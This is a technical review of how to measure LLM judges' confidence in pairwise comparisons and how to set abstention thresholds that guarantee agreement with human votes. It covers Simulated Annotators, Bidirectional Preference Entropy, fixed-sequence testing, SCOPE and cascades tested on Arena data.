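How well a judge's confidence predicts human preferences depends on the model and on how confidence is measured. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested this using votes from Arena. With ten runs per comparison, the calibration error was 0.065 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.223 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With stated confidence, Llama had the lower error, at 0.121 compared with 0.194 for Qwen.

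Swapping the order of the answers between runs adds information that repeating the same prompt can't. The simplest version gives a confidence of 1 if both orders produce the same verdict and 0.5 if the verdict flips. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, this reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.77. But because it has only two possible values, it can't rank the consistent verdicts, which are usually the majority, against each other.

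### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues' own score, Simulated Annotators, uses several prompts, each with example votes from a different person. For each of five raters, they put five comparisons and that rater's votes into a prompt, then ask the judge to predict the rater's vote on a new comparison. They average the resulting probabilities over the five prompts:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

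Here $x$ is the comparison, $y$ is A or B, $N$ is the number of simulated raters and $E_j$ is the set of examples from rater $j$. The verdict is the answer with the higher average probability, and that average is its confidence. If the five prompts give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.72.

Jung and colleagues compared this with other scores for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries with human ratings.

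| Confidence score | AlpacaEval agreement | AlpacaEval calibration error | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR calibration error | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 72.4% | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 72.0% | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 73.0% | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
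| Simulated Annotators | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

On AlpacaEval, Simulated Annotators cuts the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raises the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. It also helps weaker judges. GPT-3.5's calibration error on AlpacaEval falls from 0.293 to 0.058, and its AUROC rises from 0.581 to 0.632.

For Mistral-7B, a small open model, Jung and colleagues also tried scores based on 20 written explanations per comparison. One of these, semantic entropy, groups explanations that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. It had the highest AUROC of these scores, 0.572 on AlpacaEval. Simulated Annotators, which needs only five short replies, reached 0.632.

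Judges also tend to be less confident on comparisons that people disagree about. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new votes on each of 600 Arena comparisons and measured the share of voters who sided with the majority. That share averaged 90.2% on comparisons their judges answered and 81.5% on those where they abstained. Even voters who chose at random would side with the majority 75% of the time in groups of three and 69% in groups of five, so the difference is larger than it looks. The two groups of comparisons didn't differ significantly in the gap between the answers' lengths or in how many words the answers shared, so the judges weren't simply abstaining when two answers looked alike.

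### What random labels reveal

Jung and colleagues tested a control version of Simulated Annotators in which the example comparisons were real but a coin toss decided each vote. On AlpacaEval, the control produced about 85% of the reduction in calibration error and 78% of the increase in AUROC that the method achieved with real votes. If the method works by imitating raters, random votes should have eliminated most of these gains.

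Calibration error seems to fall mostly because confidence is lower in general. Adding agreement and calibration error, as for GPT-4o above, gives GPT-4-turbo an average confidence of about 94% without examples and 83% with them, whether the labels are real or random. Averaging over prompts that lead to different verdicts pulls the score toward 0.5. Contradictory examples may also lower the judge's confidence in each prompt.

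On TL;DR, examples with real labels raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755, while examples with random labels raised it only to 0.734. It made little difference whose votes the labels recorded, since replacing individual raters' votes with the majority's lowered the AUROC by 0.005 on AlpacaEval and did not lower it on TL;DR. The examples may teach GPT-4-turbo what people in general prefer, but these results give little evidence that it simulates particular people. A direct test would check whether GPT-4-turbo, given one rater's examples, predicts that rater's other votes better than it predicts another rater's.

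Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They compared Simulated Annotators with a score based on one randomly chosen rater, using five open judges on four datasets. Averaging over five raters raised the AUROC by a mean of only 0.004, and lowered it for 6 of the 20 judge-dataset pairs.

This is useful because many datasets have only one vote per comparison, and so no record of how individual raters differ. Jung and colleagues used the majority-label version on Arena for this reason.

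### Bidirectional Preference Entropy

Badshah and colleagues' score, Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE), combines the judge's probabilities with a position swap. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and BPE averages the probabilities it gives the same answer:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad s = -\left[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\right]$$

The entropy $s$ measures uncertainty, so the judge abstains when it is high. Suppose the judge prefers an answer with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, and

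$$s = -\left[0.65\ln 0.65 + 0.35\ln 0.35\right] = 0.65.$$

The two numbers match by coincidence. Entropy peaks at $\ln 2$, or 0.69, when the average probability is 0.5, so the judge is close to maximally uncertain. If it had preferred the same answer with probability 0.9 in both orders, the entropy would be 0.33.

The entropy formula itself doesn't improve the ranking. Entropy always falls as the average moves away from 0.5, so ranking comparisons by the average's distance from 0.5 gives the same result. Any improvement comes from using both answer orders. BPE is also the same for a judge that gives 0.9 and 0.4 as for one that gives 0.65 both times, although position bias affects only the first.

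The table shows each score's AUROC in Badshah and colleagues' tests. They ran Simulated Annotators only on the two smaller judges because of its cost.

| Judge and data | Probability in one order | Agreement across a swap | BPE | Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.704 | 0.679 | 0.777 | 0.600 |
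| Qwen2.5-14B, Arena | 0.697 | 0.680 | 0.744 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MT-Bench | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.729 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Arena | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.742 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.744 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.736 | – |

BPE has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead over the ordinary probability is large only for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-70B, a second call to the judge raises AUROC by at most 0.003. On Skywork-Critic, a judge trained to compare answers, BPE ranked verdicts slightly worse than the ordinary probability on two of three datasets. BPE reduced the calibration error for all of these judges.

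### Why the studies disagree

Simulated Annotators did better than the ordinary probability in Jung and colleagues' tests but worse in Badshah and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that the two groups computed its confidence score differently. Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities, while Badshah and colleagues counted how many of the five prompts gave the same verdict. With two possible verdicts, that count allows only three scores: 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Five verdicts for A score 1 whether each had a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. The resulting ties bring the AUROC closer to 0.5.

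Jin and colleagues' results support this explanation. They averaged probabilities, as Jung and colleagues did. With Qwen2.5-32B on Arena, they got an AUROC of 0.731 for Simulated Annotators and 0.729 for the ordinary probability. Badshah and colleagues got 0.732 for the ordinary probability with the same judge, so the two tests seem comparable. When Simulated Annotators averages probabilities, it performs about as well there as the ordinary probability.

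The benefit of Simulated Annotators also depends on the dataset. Across Jin and colleagues' five judges, it changed the AUROC by between −0.010 and +0.012 on Arena, compared with the ordinary probability. It raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.033 on AlpacaEval and by 0.074 to 0.103 on HH-RLHF, where people rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Example votes may help most when the raters' standards differ from the judge's. Badshah and colleagues didn't test HH-RLHF or AlpacaEval, so their datasets may have put Simulated Annotators at a disadvantage.

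GPT-4-turbo may also make better use of the examples than small Qwen models do. Its AUROC gain on AlpacaEval was 0.081, more than twice that of any open judge Jin and colleagues tested on the same benchmark.

Results can differ even with the same judge and benchmark. With Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, Jung and colleagues found that Simulated Annotators raised the AUROC from 0.457 to 0.632, while Jin and colleagues found almost no change, from 0.580 to 0.582. The choice of comparisons, examples or model version must therefore matter a lot. None of the three studies compares BPE with the averaged form of Simulated Annotators, on GPT-4 or any other judge, so we can't tell from them which is better.

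### Does GPT-4's agreement always rise with confidence?

Jin and colleagues sorted GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval into bins by confidence, using Jung and colleagues' data and 500 more examples. Agreement with people did not always rise with confidence, whether confidence was measured by the ordinary probability or by Simulated Annotators. This matters because methods for choosing a threshold usually start at high confidence and work down, on the assumption that agreement falls along the way.

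Some of these dips are probably due to chance. If 500 verdicts fell evenly into ten bins, each bin would have 50, and a bin with a true agreement rate of 75% could easily have an observed rate from 63% to 87%. An AUROC of 0.72 is also compatible with a few dips, since it measures the ranking as a whole.

### Training a confidence model

When human labels are available, calibration error is easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen to make the probabilities fit the labels. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to lower the calibration error of Gemma-2-9B, an open model, from 0.129 to 0.083. The paper's best method for retraining the whole model reached 0.088, though it also raised agreement with the majority label from 81% to 87%. But the labels came from another model playing different people, so these figures don't measure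 agreement with real raters. Temperature scaling also can't raise the AUROC, because it leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged.

Radharapu and colleagues trained a small model, called a probe, to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. On human votes from Arena, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the probe's calibration error was 0.047, compared with 0.121 for the judge's stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, the probe underestimated how often the judge was right, and stated confidence was better calibrated. Outside researchers can't use this method on GPT-4, because OpenAI doesn't give them access to its activations.

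Jin and colleagues' confidence model takes only the judge's probabilities as input. To get them, the method starts, like Simulated Annotators, with five example votes from each of five raters. The judge then compares the answers once for each non-empty subset of a rater's examples, with that subset in the prompt. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five raters give 155 prompts and 155 probabilities. A small neural network turns these into one confidence score.

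To train the network, Jin and colleagues pair a comparison where the judge agreed with the human label with one where it didn't. The network incurs a penalty unless it scores the agreeing verdict higher by at least a margin $\gamma$. This comes close to training for AUROC directly, since AUROC is the share of such pairs in the right order. A larger margin forces a clearer separation but is harder to achieve. The training therefore adjusts the margin as it goes, by minimizing

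$$\text{ranking loss}_\gamma + \beta\,\frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\gamma},$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ measures the size of the network's weights and $\beta$ is a small constant. The second term favors small weights and a large margin, which in Jin and colleagues' theory make the ranking more likely to hold on new comparisons.

The method trains a separate network for each judge and dataset, on about 3,000 additional examples. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, its AUROC was 0.706 on AlpacaEval and 0.784 on Arena, compared with 0.610 and 0.751 for Simulated Annotators. Without the margin, the same network reached 0.659 and 0.761, so the margin accounts for about half of the gain on AlpacaEval and most of it on Arena. The paper doesn't report these figures for GPT-4. The method needs 31 times as many calls per comparison as Simulated Annotators.

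Jin and colleagues then used the scores in two cascades, in which a cheap judge passes its low-confidence comparisons to a stronger one. Both cascades ended with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The target was 85% agreement on the comparisons each cascade answered, and the table shows how often the cascades met it across 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

| Dataset | Llama cascade, Simulated Annotators | Llama cascade, trained model | Mistral cascade, Simulated Annotators | Mistral cascade, trained model |
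|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The trained model does better in all eight cases, by 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points, but it reaches 90% in only two. Jung and colleagues' procedure for setting the threshold should succeed about 90% of the time even with a poor confidence score, because a poor score should only make the judge abstain more often. Dips in the relation between confidence and agreement therefore can't explain a success rate of 37%. Jin and colleagues may have applied the procedure differently, or their calibration and test comparisons may have differed systematically.

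## How a confidence threshold can guarantee a level of agreement

A judge that abstains needs a confidence threshold, but a threshold that worked well on past comparisons may do worse on new ones. Jung and colleagues use human-labelled comparisons to choose a threshold so that agreement on the comparisons the judge answers reaches a target with a stated probability, such as 90% agreement with 90% probability. This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor. SCOPE, a rule from Badshah and colleagues, accepts more verdicts but guarantees the target only on average. Its proof also has a gap, which matters when the confidence score doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

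### Selective risk

The theory comes from work on image recognition. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that may decline to label an image. They defined selective risk as the error rate on the images that the classifier does label. For a judge, an error is a verdict that differs from the human label, so the selective risk at threshold $\lambda$ is

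$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{verdict} \neq \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda).$$

This is one minus agreement on the answered subset. A target agreement of 90% means a target risk $\alpha$ of 0.10.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier mislabelled about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs when it had to label them all. With a target error rate of 2%, their method labelled 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

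Choosing the lowest threshold at which the judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of the calibration set leaves no margin for luck. If the set happens to contain few disagreements, the threshold comes out too low, and trying many thresholds makes this more likely. Jung and colleagues therefore add a second number, $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of choosing a threshold that misses the target. They use $\delta = 0.10$.

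### Lowering the threshold step by step

Their procedure starts with the judge's verdict and confidence on every comparison in the calibration set.

1. Start with a high threshold. Count the verdicts at or above it, $n$, and how many of them disagree with the human label, $k$.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate at this threshold.
3. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, lower the threshold and repeat.
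4. Stop the first time the bound exceeds $\alpha$, and keep the last threshold that passed.

The bound uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of disagreements among $n$ independent verdicts:

$$R^+ = \sup\left\{R : \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} R^i (1-R)^{n-i} \geq \delta\right\}$$

$R^+$ is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer disagreements is at least $\delta$. The calculation is exact, even for small samples.

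The table shows an invented run on 500 calibration comparisons, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.10.

| Threshold | Verdicts | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 9.9% | pass |
| 0.80 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% | stop |

At a threshold of 0.80, the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. The procedure therefore keeps the threshold at 0.85, where the judge answers about 40% of new comparisons.

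The starting threshold can't be so high that too few verdicts reach it. Even with no disagreements, the bound stays above 10% until 22 verdicts are included, since $0.9^{21}$ is 0.109 and $0.9^{22}$ is 0.098. Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of a starting threshold. If only 15 verdicts reached that score, the rule, read literally, would stop at once and the judge would abstain on everything. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this in a similar procedure for image classifiers by skipping thresholds that fewer than 25 predictions pass.

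### Why the guarantee holds

Jung and colleagues' theorem states that the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \leq \alpha\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. With the numbers above, at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a threshold at which the judge truly agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

A binomial bound is wrong at most 10% of the time for one threshold chosen in advance, but the procedure tests many thresholds. Someone who tries fifty and keeps the most convenient one could be wrong much more often.

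Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from highest to lowest, solves this. The first threshold at which the true disagreement rate exceeds 10% is unknown, but it depends only on the judge and the population of comparisons, not on which calibration set was drawn. The procedure can't end at a threshold that misses the target without first accepting this one. That happens at most 10% of the time, because the bound for a single threshold is too low no more often than that. Otherwise, the procedure stops earlier, at a threshold that meets the target.

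This is fixed-sequence testing, a method from the statistics of clinical trials. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the same short proof. Jung and colleagues' proof leaves the step out. It shows that the bound is valid for each threshold separately, then applies it to the chosen threshold as if the calibration data had not been used to choose it. Their theorem is still correct, because testing the thresholds in a fixed order makes the bound valid for the chosen one too.

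Geifman and El-Yaniv instead search by repeated halving and divide $\delta$ among the tests. With 500 calibration examples, each of the nine tests gets a share of about 1.1%. Among 200 verdicts, this permits 10 disagreements, whereas fixed-sequence testing permits 14, so the judge must abstain more often to get the same guarantee.

### If agreement doesn't rise steadily with confidence

Several papers say that the guarantee depends on disagreement falling as confidence rises. Jung and colleagues write that this tendency lets them use fixed-sequence testing. Jin and colleagues call it a key assumption of the method. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) says that valid threshold calibration requires it.

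But the argument above doesn't depend on that assumption. It needs a first threshold that misses the target, whether or not later ones do too. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the thresholds can be tested in any order chosen without looking at the calibration data. *When to Forget* (2026) uses the same kind of test to decide what an AI agent can drop from its working memory, and also notes that risk may go up and down along the list of thresholds.

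The guarantee holds even if the confidence score has nothing to do with whether people agree with the judge, though the judge is then useless. If the judge is wrong 25% of the time at every level of confidence, every threshold misses a 10% error target. The procedure wrongly passes the first threshold in at most 10% of calibration sets, and in the rest the judge abstains on everything.

An uneven relation between confidence and agreement reduces coverage. Suppose the true disagreement rate is 8% at a threshold of 0.9, 12% at 0.8 and 9% at 0.7. The best choice is 0.7, but the procedure must pass 0.8 to reach it. With 200 verdicts at 0.8, it would pass only about 1.5% of the time. It therefore almost always stops too early, and the judge abstains on many comparisons it could have answered within the target.

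Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: start the search at several thresholds and divide $\delta$ among them. With two starting points, each test on 200 verdicts allows 12 disagreements instead of 14. In the example, a second start at 0.7 would let the procedure get past the bump. One could also set aside some of the labelled comparisons, use them to find a promising order for testing the thresholds, and run the tests on the rest.

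The dips that Jin and colleagues found in GPT-4's agreement also overstate the problem somewhat, because they appear within separate bands of confidence, while selective risk is the average disagreement over all verdicts above the threshold. If disagreement is 5%, 12% and 10% in three equally large bands, from most to least confident, the last two bands are out of order, but selective risk still rises as the threshold falls, from 5% to 8.5% and then 9%. The confidence model that Jin and colleagues trained can still be useful, because ranking verdicts more accurately lets the judge answer more comparisons at the same target level of agreement.

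### SCOPE's running total

Badshah and colleagues replace the binomial bound with a simple sum, which they take from *LEC* (2025), a paper on when language models should decline to answer. Each accepted verdict that matches the human label earns $\alpha$, and each one that doesn't costs $1 - \alpha$. A threshold is acceptable if costs minus earnings come to at most −1:

$$\sum_{i\,\text{accepted}} (E_i - \alpha) \leq -1,$$

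where $E_i$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. At a 10% target, one disagreement uses up the earnings of nine correct verdicts. If the total is exactly zero, the observed disagreement rate is exactly 10%.

The −1 is a safety margin for one new comparison. That comparison can add at most 0.9, so the total stays below zero even if the judge gets it wrong.

SCOPE takes the loosest threshold that satisfies the rule, even if a stricter one fails it. In the invented example, suppose the judge has 32 disagreements in 330 verdicts at a threshold of 0.75, and 43 in 390 at 0.70. The totals are −1 and +4, so SCOPE would choose 0.75 if no lower threshold passed. The judge would then answer 66% of comparisons, up from 40% under the binomial procedure.

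### Both rules on 200 verdicts

With 200 accepted verdicts and $k$ disagreements, SCOPE's total is

$$0.9k - 0.1(200 - k) = k - 20.$$

This is at most −1 when $k$ is 19 or less, so SCOPE permits an observed disagreement rate of 9.5%.

The binomial rule uses the probability of seeing so few disagreements if the true disagreement rate were 10%. That probability is 9.3% for 14 or fewer disagreements and 14.3% for 15 or fewer. Only the first is within the 10% allowance, so the rule permits at most 14 disagreements, or 7%.

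The next table shows how often each rule would accept a single fixed threshold with 200 verdicts, depending on the true disagreement rate.

| True disagreement rate | Binomial rule accepts (14 or fewer) | SCOPE accepts (19 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 78% | 98% |
| 8% | 36% | 82% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 12% | 1% | 16% |

The binomial rule rarely accepts a threshold that misses the target, but it also rejects many that meet it. When the true rate is 8%, it rejects an acceptable threshold almost two-thirds of the time. SCOPE rejects fewer acceptable thresholds but more often accepts one that misses the target.

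With more labels, the two rules permit closer rates of disagreement. For 2,000 accepted verdicts, the binomial rule permits 182 disagreements (9.1%) and SCOPE permits 199 (just under 10%). The binomial rule's margin grows only with the square root of the number of verdicts, so it shrinks as a share of them, while SCOPE's margin is always one disagreement.

### On average or for the calibration set in hand

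Most users calibrate a judge once and then rely on it. Jung and colleagues guarantee at most a 10% chance that the threshold from that one calibration has a true disagreement rate above the target. SCOPE guarantees the average rate over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. If half of those sets led to a true rate of 6% and half to 14%, with equal coverage, the average would be 10% and SCOPE's guarantee would hold. But a user who drew one of the worse sets would have a judge that disagreed with people 14% of the time, and would see no sign of the problem.

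A guarantee that holds on average is enough for someone who recalibrates often, such as a company that sets a new threshold for each of hundreds of evaluation projects and cares about the total number of bad verdicts. It is less suitable for a single benchmark that many people rely on.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on a large image-recognition test, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. An average-based rule, similar to SCOPE's but without the margin of 1, had an accuracy slightly below 90%. Fixed-sequence testing had an accuracy well above 90%, and its thresholds varied more between calibration sets.

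### The gap in SCOPE's proof

According to Badshah and colleagues' theorem, the average disagreement rate among accepted verdicts is at most $\alpha$ if the calibration and new comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The theorem is stated for any confidence score, but it is false in this general form.

The judge from before, which is wrong 25% of the time whatever its confidence, is a counterexample. If the ten most confident verdicts in the calibration set are all correct, their total is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the threshold just below them satisfies SCOPE's rule. This happens in $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of calibration sets, and other lucky runs can also satisfy the rule. The judge is still wrong 25% of the time when it answers a new comparison, so the average error rate over all accepted verdicts is 25%, not 10%.

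The argument wrongly treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration ones after the threshold has been chosen. SCOPE chose that threshold because the calibration verdicts above it looked good, without using the new comparison. A lucky run of calibration verdicts can also lead the binomial procedure to choose a bad threshold, but its guarantee already allows for failure in up to 10% of calibration sets.

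For many problems in this branch of statistics the swap does no harm, because moving the threshold in one direction can only reduce the loss. With SCOPE's sum, lowering the threshold raises the total if the next verdict is wrong and reduces it if the verdict is right. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same sum and says this is why the standard result doesn't apply. It instead gives a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

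Angelopoulos shows that the average-based rule can exceed its target only by a limited amount, which depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. If the confidence score ranks verdicts well, the threshold barely moves, so any excess is small. On the image-recognition test, the estimated limit was 0.006.

That figure applies to the sum averaged over all examples, including those the classifier declined to label. Dividing it by coverage converts it to an error rate among accepted verdicts, but Angelopoulos's corollary omits this step. After the division, 0.006 becomes one percentage point for a judge that answers 60% of comparisons, but 30 points for one that answers 2%, which makes the guarantee worthless. This happens in the counterexample because a judge with an uninformative score almost never answers.

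*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the quality of the score. The possible excess over the target is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$ for $m$ thresholds and $n$ calibration examples. For 100 thresholds and 500 examples, this is about 0.1 before multiplying by any constants, which is as large as the target. So SCOPE is probably safe to use with a reasonably good score and moderate coverage, but it lacks the unconditional guarantee that its theorem claims.

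### Dividing the allowance in a cascade

Jung and colleagues extend their procedure to a cascade, in which Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the comparisons that Mistral-7B abstains on, and GPT-4-turbo takes the rest. Each judge gets its own threshold, set with the same target $\alpha$ but only a third of the allowance $\delta$.

Each judge's disagreement rate on the comparisons it answers is within the target with probability at least $1 - \delta/3$. The chance that at least one of the three judges exceeds the target is therefore at most $\delta$, because it can't be greater than the sum of their individual chances. If none exceeds the target, the cascade doesn't either, because its disagreement rate is a weighted average of theirs. For example, if the judges answer 60%, 30% and 10% of the accepted comparisons and disagree with people on 8%, 9% and 10% of them, the cascade's rate is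 8.5%.

Splitting the allowance makes each test stricter. Among 200 verdicts, each judge may have up to 12 disagreements instead of 14, and a judge with no disagreements needs 33 verdicts to pass instead of 22. Later judges also have fewer calibration comparisons, because earlier judges have answered some of them.

Jung and colleagues use one calibration set for all the judges. After setting the first judge's threshold, they remove the comparisons it answers and calibrate the second judge on the rest. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) warns that such selection can make the calibration examples differ systematically from new ones. Jung and colleagues' proof doesn't address this problem, and the binomial calculation for the second judge is not quite exact.

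In the invented run, the first judge's search stopped at 0.80 and kept 0.85 as the threshold, so the second judge takes over all comparisons below 0.85. Sixty of these lie between 0.80 and 0.85. The search stopped at 0.80 because the first judge had too many disagreements, eight of them in this band, so these 60 comparisons are likely to be harder for the first judge than a fresh sample from the same band would be. The comparisons below 0.80 don't have this problem, because the search never used their labels.

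If the two judges tend to fail on the same comparisons, as models often do, the second judge will look slightly worse in calibration than it really is. Its threshold will then be a little too strict, which reduces coverage but doesn't endanger the guarantee. The threshold would be too lenient only if the second judge did unusually well where the first did badly. Smaller steps between thresholds also shrink the effect, because the band then contains only one or two comparisons.

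A user who wants an exact guarantee can calibrate each judge on a separate set, but this requires more labels. An option that needs fewer is to calibrate the second judge only on comparisons below 0.80 and have the cascade abstain on those between 0.80 and 0.85. The same reasoning doesn't apply to SCOPE, which uses the labels at every threshold before choosing one. For routing between two models, *LEC* sets both thresholds together.

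### What the guarantee covers

All of these results assume that new comparisons come from the same population as the calibration set. The guarantee can fail if users start asking different questions or developers test a new kind of assistant.

The comparisons used to set the threshold often differ from new ones because they exclude ties. Badshah and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called a tie, and so do Jung and colleagues on AlpacaEval and TL;DR. Nobody knows in advance which new comparisons people would call a tie, so the judge will answer some of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover those verdicts. By the estimate from the 2023 data, Arena visitors named no winner in about a quarter of their votes.

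The type of label also affects how many comparisons a judge can answer. Arena has only one vote per comparison, so a 90% target there means agreeing with a single visitor 90% of the time, which even a perfect judge can't do on comparisons that divide people. In the earlier example, people were unanimous on 58% of comparisons and split 65 to 35 on the rest. A perfect judge that knew which comparisons were unanimous could answer at most 81% of all comparisons at a 90% target, and 68% at a 95% target. Human disagreement therefore makes some abstention unavoidable, however good the judge or its confidence score.

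The guarantee also applies to the true disagreement rate, not the rate in any particular batch. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 8% meets a 10% target, but it will disagree with people more than ten times in about 18% of batches of 100 answered comparisons. A valid threshold can therefore fail a test on a small batch.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the answered subset as a whole. In the invented run, the judge disagreed with people on 7% of verdicts with confidence of 0.85 or higher, but on 11% (9 of 80) of those between 0.85 and 0.90. A verdict just above the threshold is less reliable than the target suggests, and one far above it is more reliable. Similarly, a judge could meet a 90% target overall while agreeing with people on 95% of writing questions and only 75% of math questions.

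Angelopoulos and colleagues' framework can guarantee several rates at once, so it could provide a separate guarantee for each type of question. A threshold then passes only if the bound for every type is within the target. With 100 writing and 100 math verdicts, each type may have at most five disagreements, so the judge is allowed ten in all instead of the 14 allowed when the types are pooled. The separate guarantees are more specific, but the user has to accept more abstentions or collect more labels.

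## Selective judging tested on chat data

When a judge abstains on chat comparisons it is unsure about, it agrees with people more often on the rest. In the main test, on Chatbot Arena votes, agreement rose from about 78% to 86%, but the judges left 37% of the comparisons unanswered. People also disagree with one another more on the unanswered comparisons, so a single human reviewer would probably match the original votes there no better than GPT-4 does. Using cheaper judges first saves money, but the savings are smaller than the headline figures.

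### The Arena experiment

Jung and colleagues tested their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo on 5,200 Arena comparisons, each with one human vote. They split the data randomly 1,000 times, each time setting the three thresholds on 500 comparisons and measuring agreement on other comparisons. A split succeeded if agreement on the test comparisons that the cascade answered reached the target. The procedure allows a 10% chance of missing the target, so about 90% of splits should succeed.

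The confidence score was Simulated Annotators, with between one and five prompts per judge.

| Judge | Target | Agreement on answered comparisons | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention, one prompt | 80% | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
| Cascade, one prompt | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Cascade with Mixtral-8x7B in place of GPT-4-turbo | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% |
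| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention, five prompts | 85% | 78.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Cascade, one prompt | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 90.3% |
| Cascade, five prompts | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In their abstract, Jung and colleagues describe the 80% result as a guarantee of over 80% agreement at almost 80% coverage. A cascade without GPT-4 reaches the same target, but its coverage is about nine percentage points lower.

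GPT-4-turbo's 13.9% success rate is due to luck. The model agrees with people on 77.8% of comparisons overall, so it reaches 80% only when the test set happens to be easy. It would almost never have reached 80% if each test had used all 4,700 comparisons left after calibration. The 13.9% rate is consistent with test sets of around 400 comparisons, where agreement varies by about two points from split to split.

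At the 85% target with five prompts, GPT-3.5 gave 58.8% of the verdicts, Mistral-7B 23.7% and GPT-4-turbo 17.5%. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a user asked who "Nicola Tesla" was. One assistant replied in four words and the other wrote a paragraph that called Tesla "she". Mistral-7B was confident enough to pick the paragraph, and all the human raters agreed.

A confident verdict from GPT-4-turbo can favor an answer with mistakes in it, even when all the raters agree with the verdict. In one example, a user asked how to say "the cat likes chicken" in an invented language. One assistant gave the phrase for "the chicken is white". The other used the right words in the wrong order, so its sentence meant "the chicken likes the cat". GPT-4-turbo and all the raters preferred the second answer.

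### Simpler ways to set the threshold

Jung and colleagues compared their procedure with two simpler rules. One takes the judge's confidence at face value and accepts any verdict with a score of at least 0.85. The other picks the lowest threshold at which agreement on the calibration set reaches 85%, without allowing for sampling error.

| Rule, with an 85% target on Arena | Coverage | Success rate |
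|---|---|---|
| Confidence at face value, GPT-4-turbo | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Confidence at face value, cascade | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| No margin, Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% |
| No margin, GPT-3.5 | 40.5% | 57.2% |
| No margin, GPT-4-turbo | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with margin | 63.2% | 91.0% |

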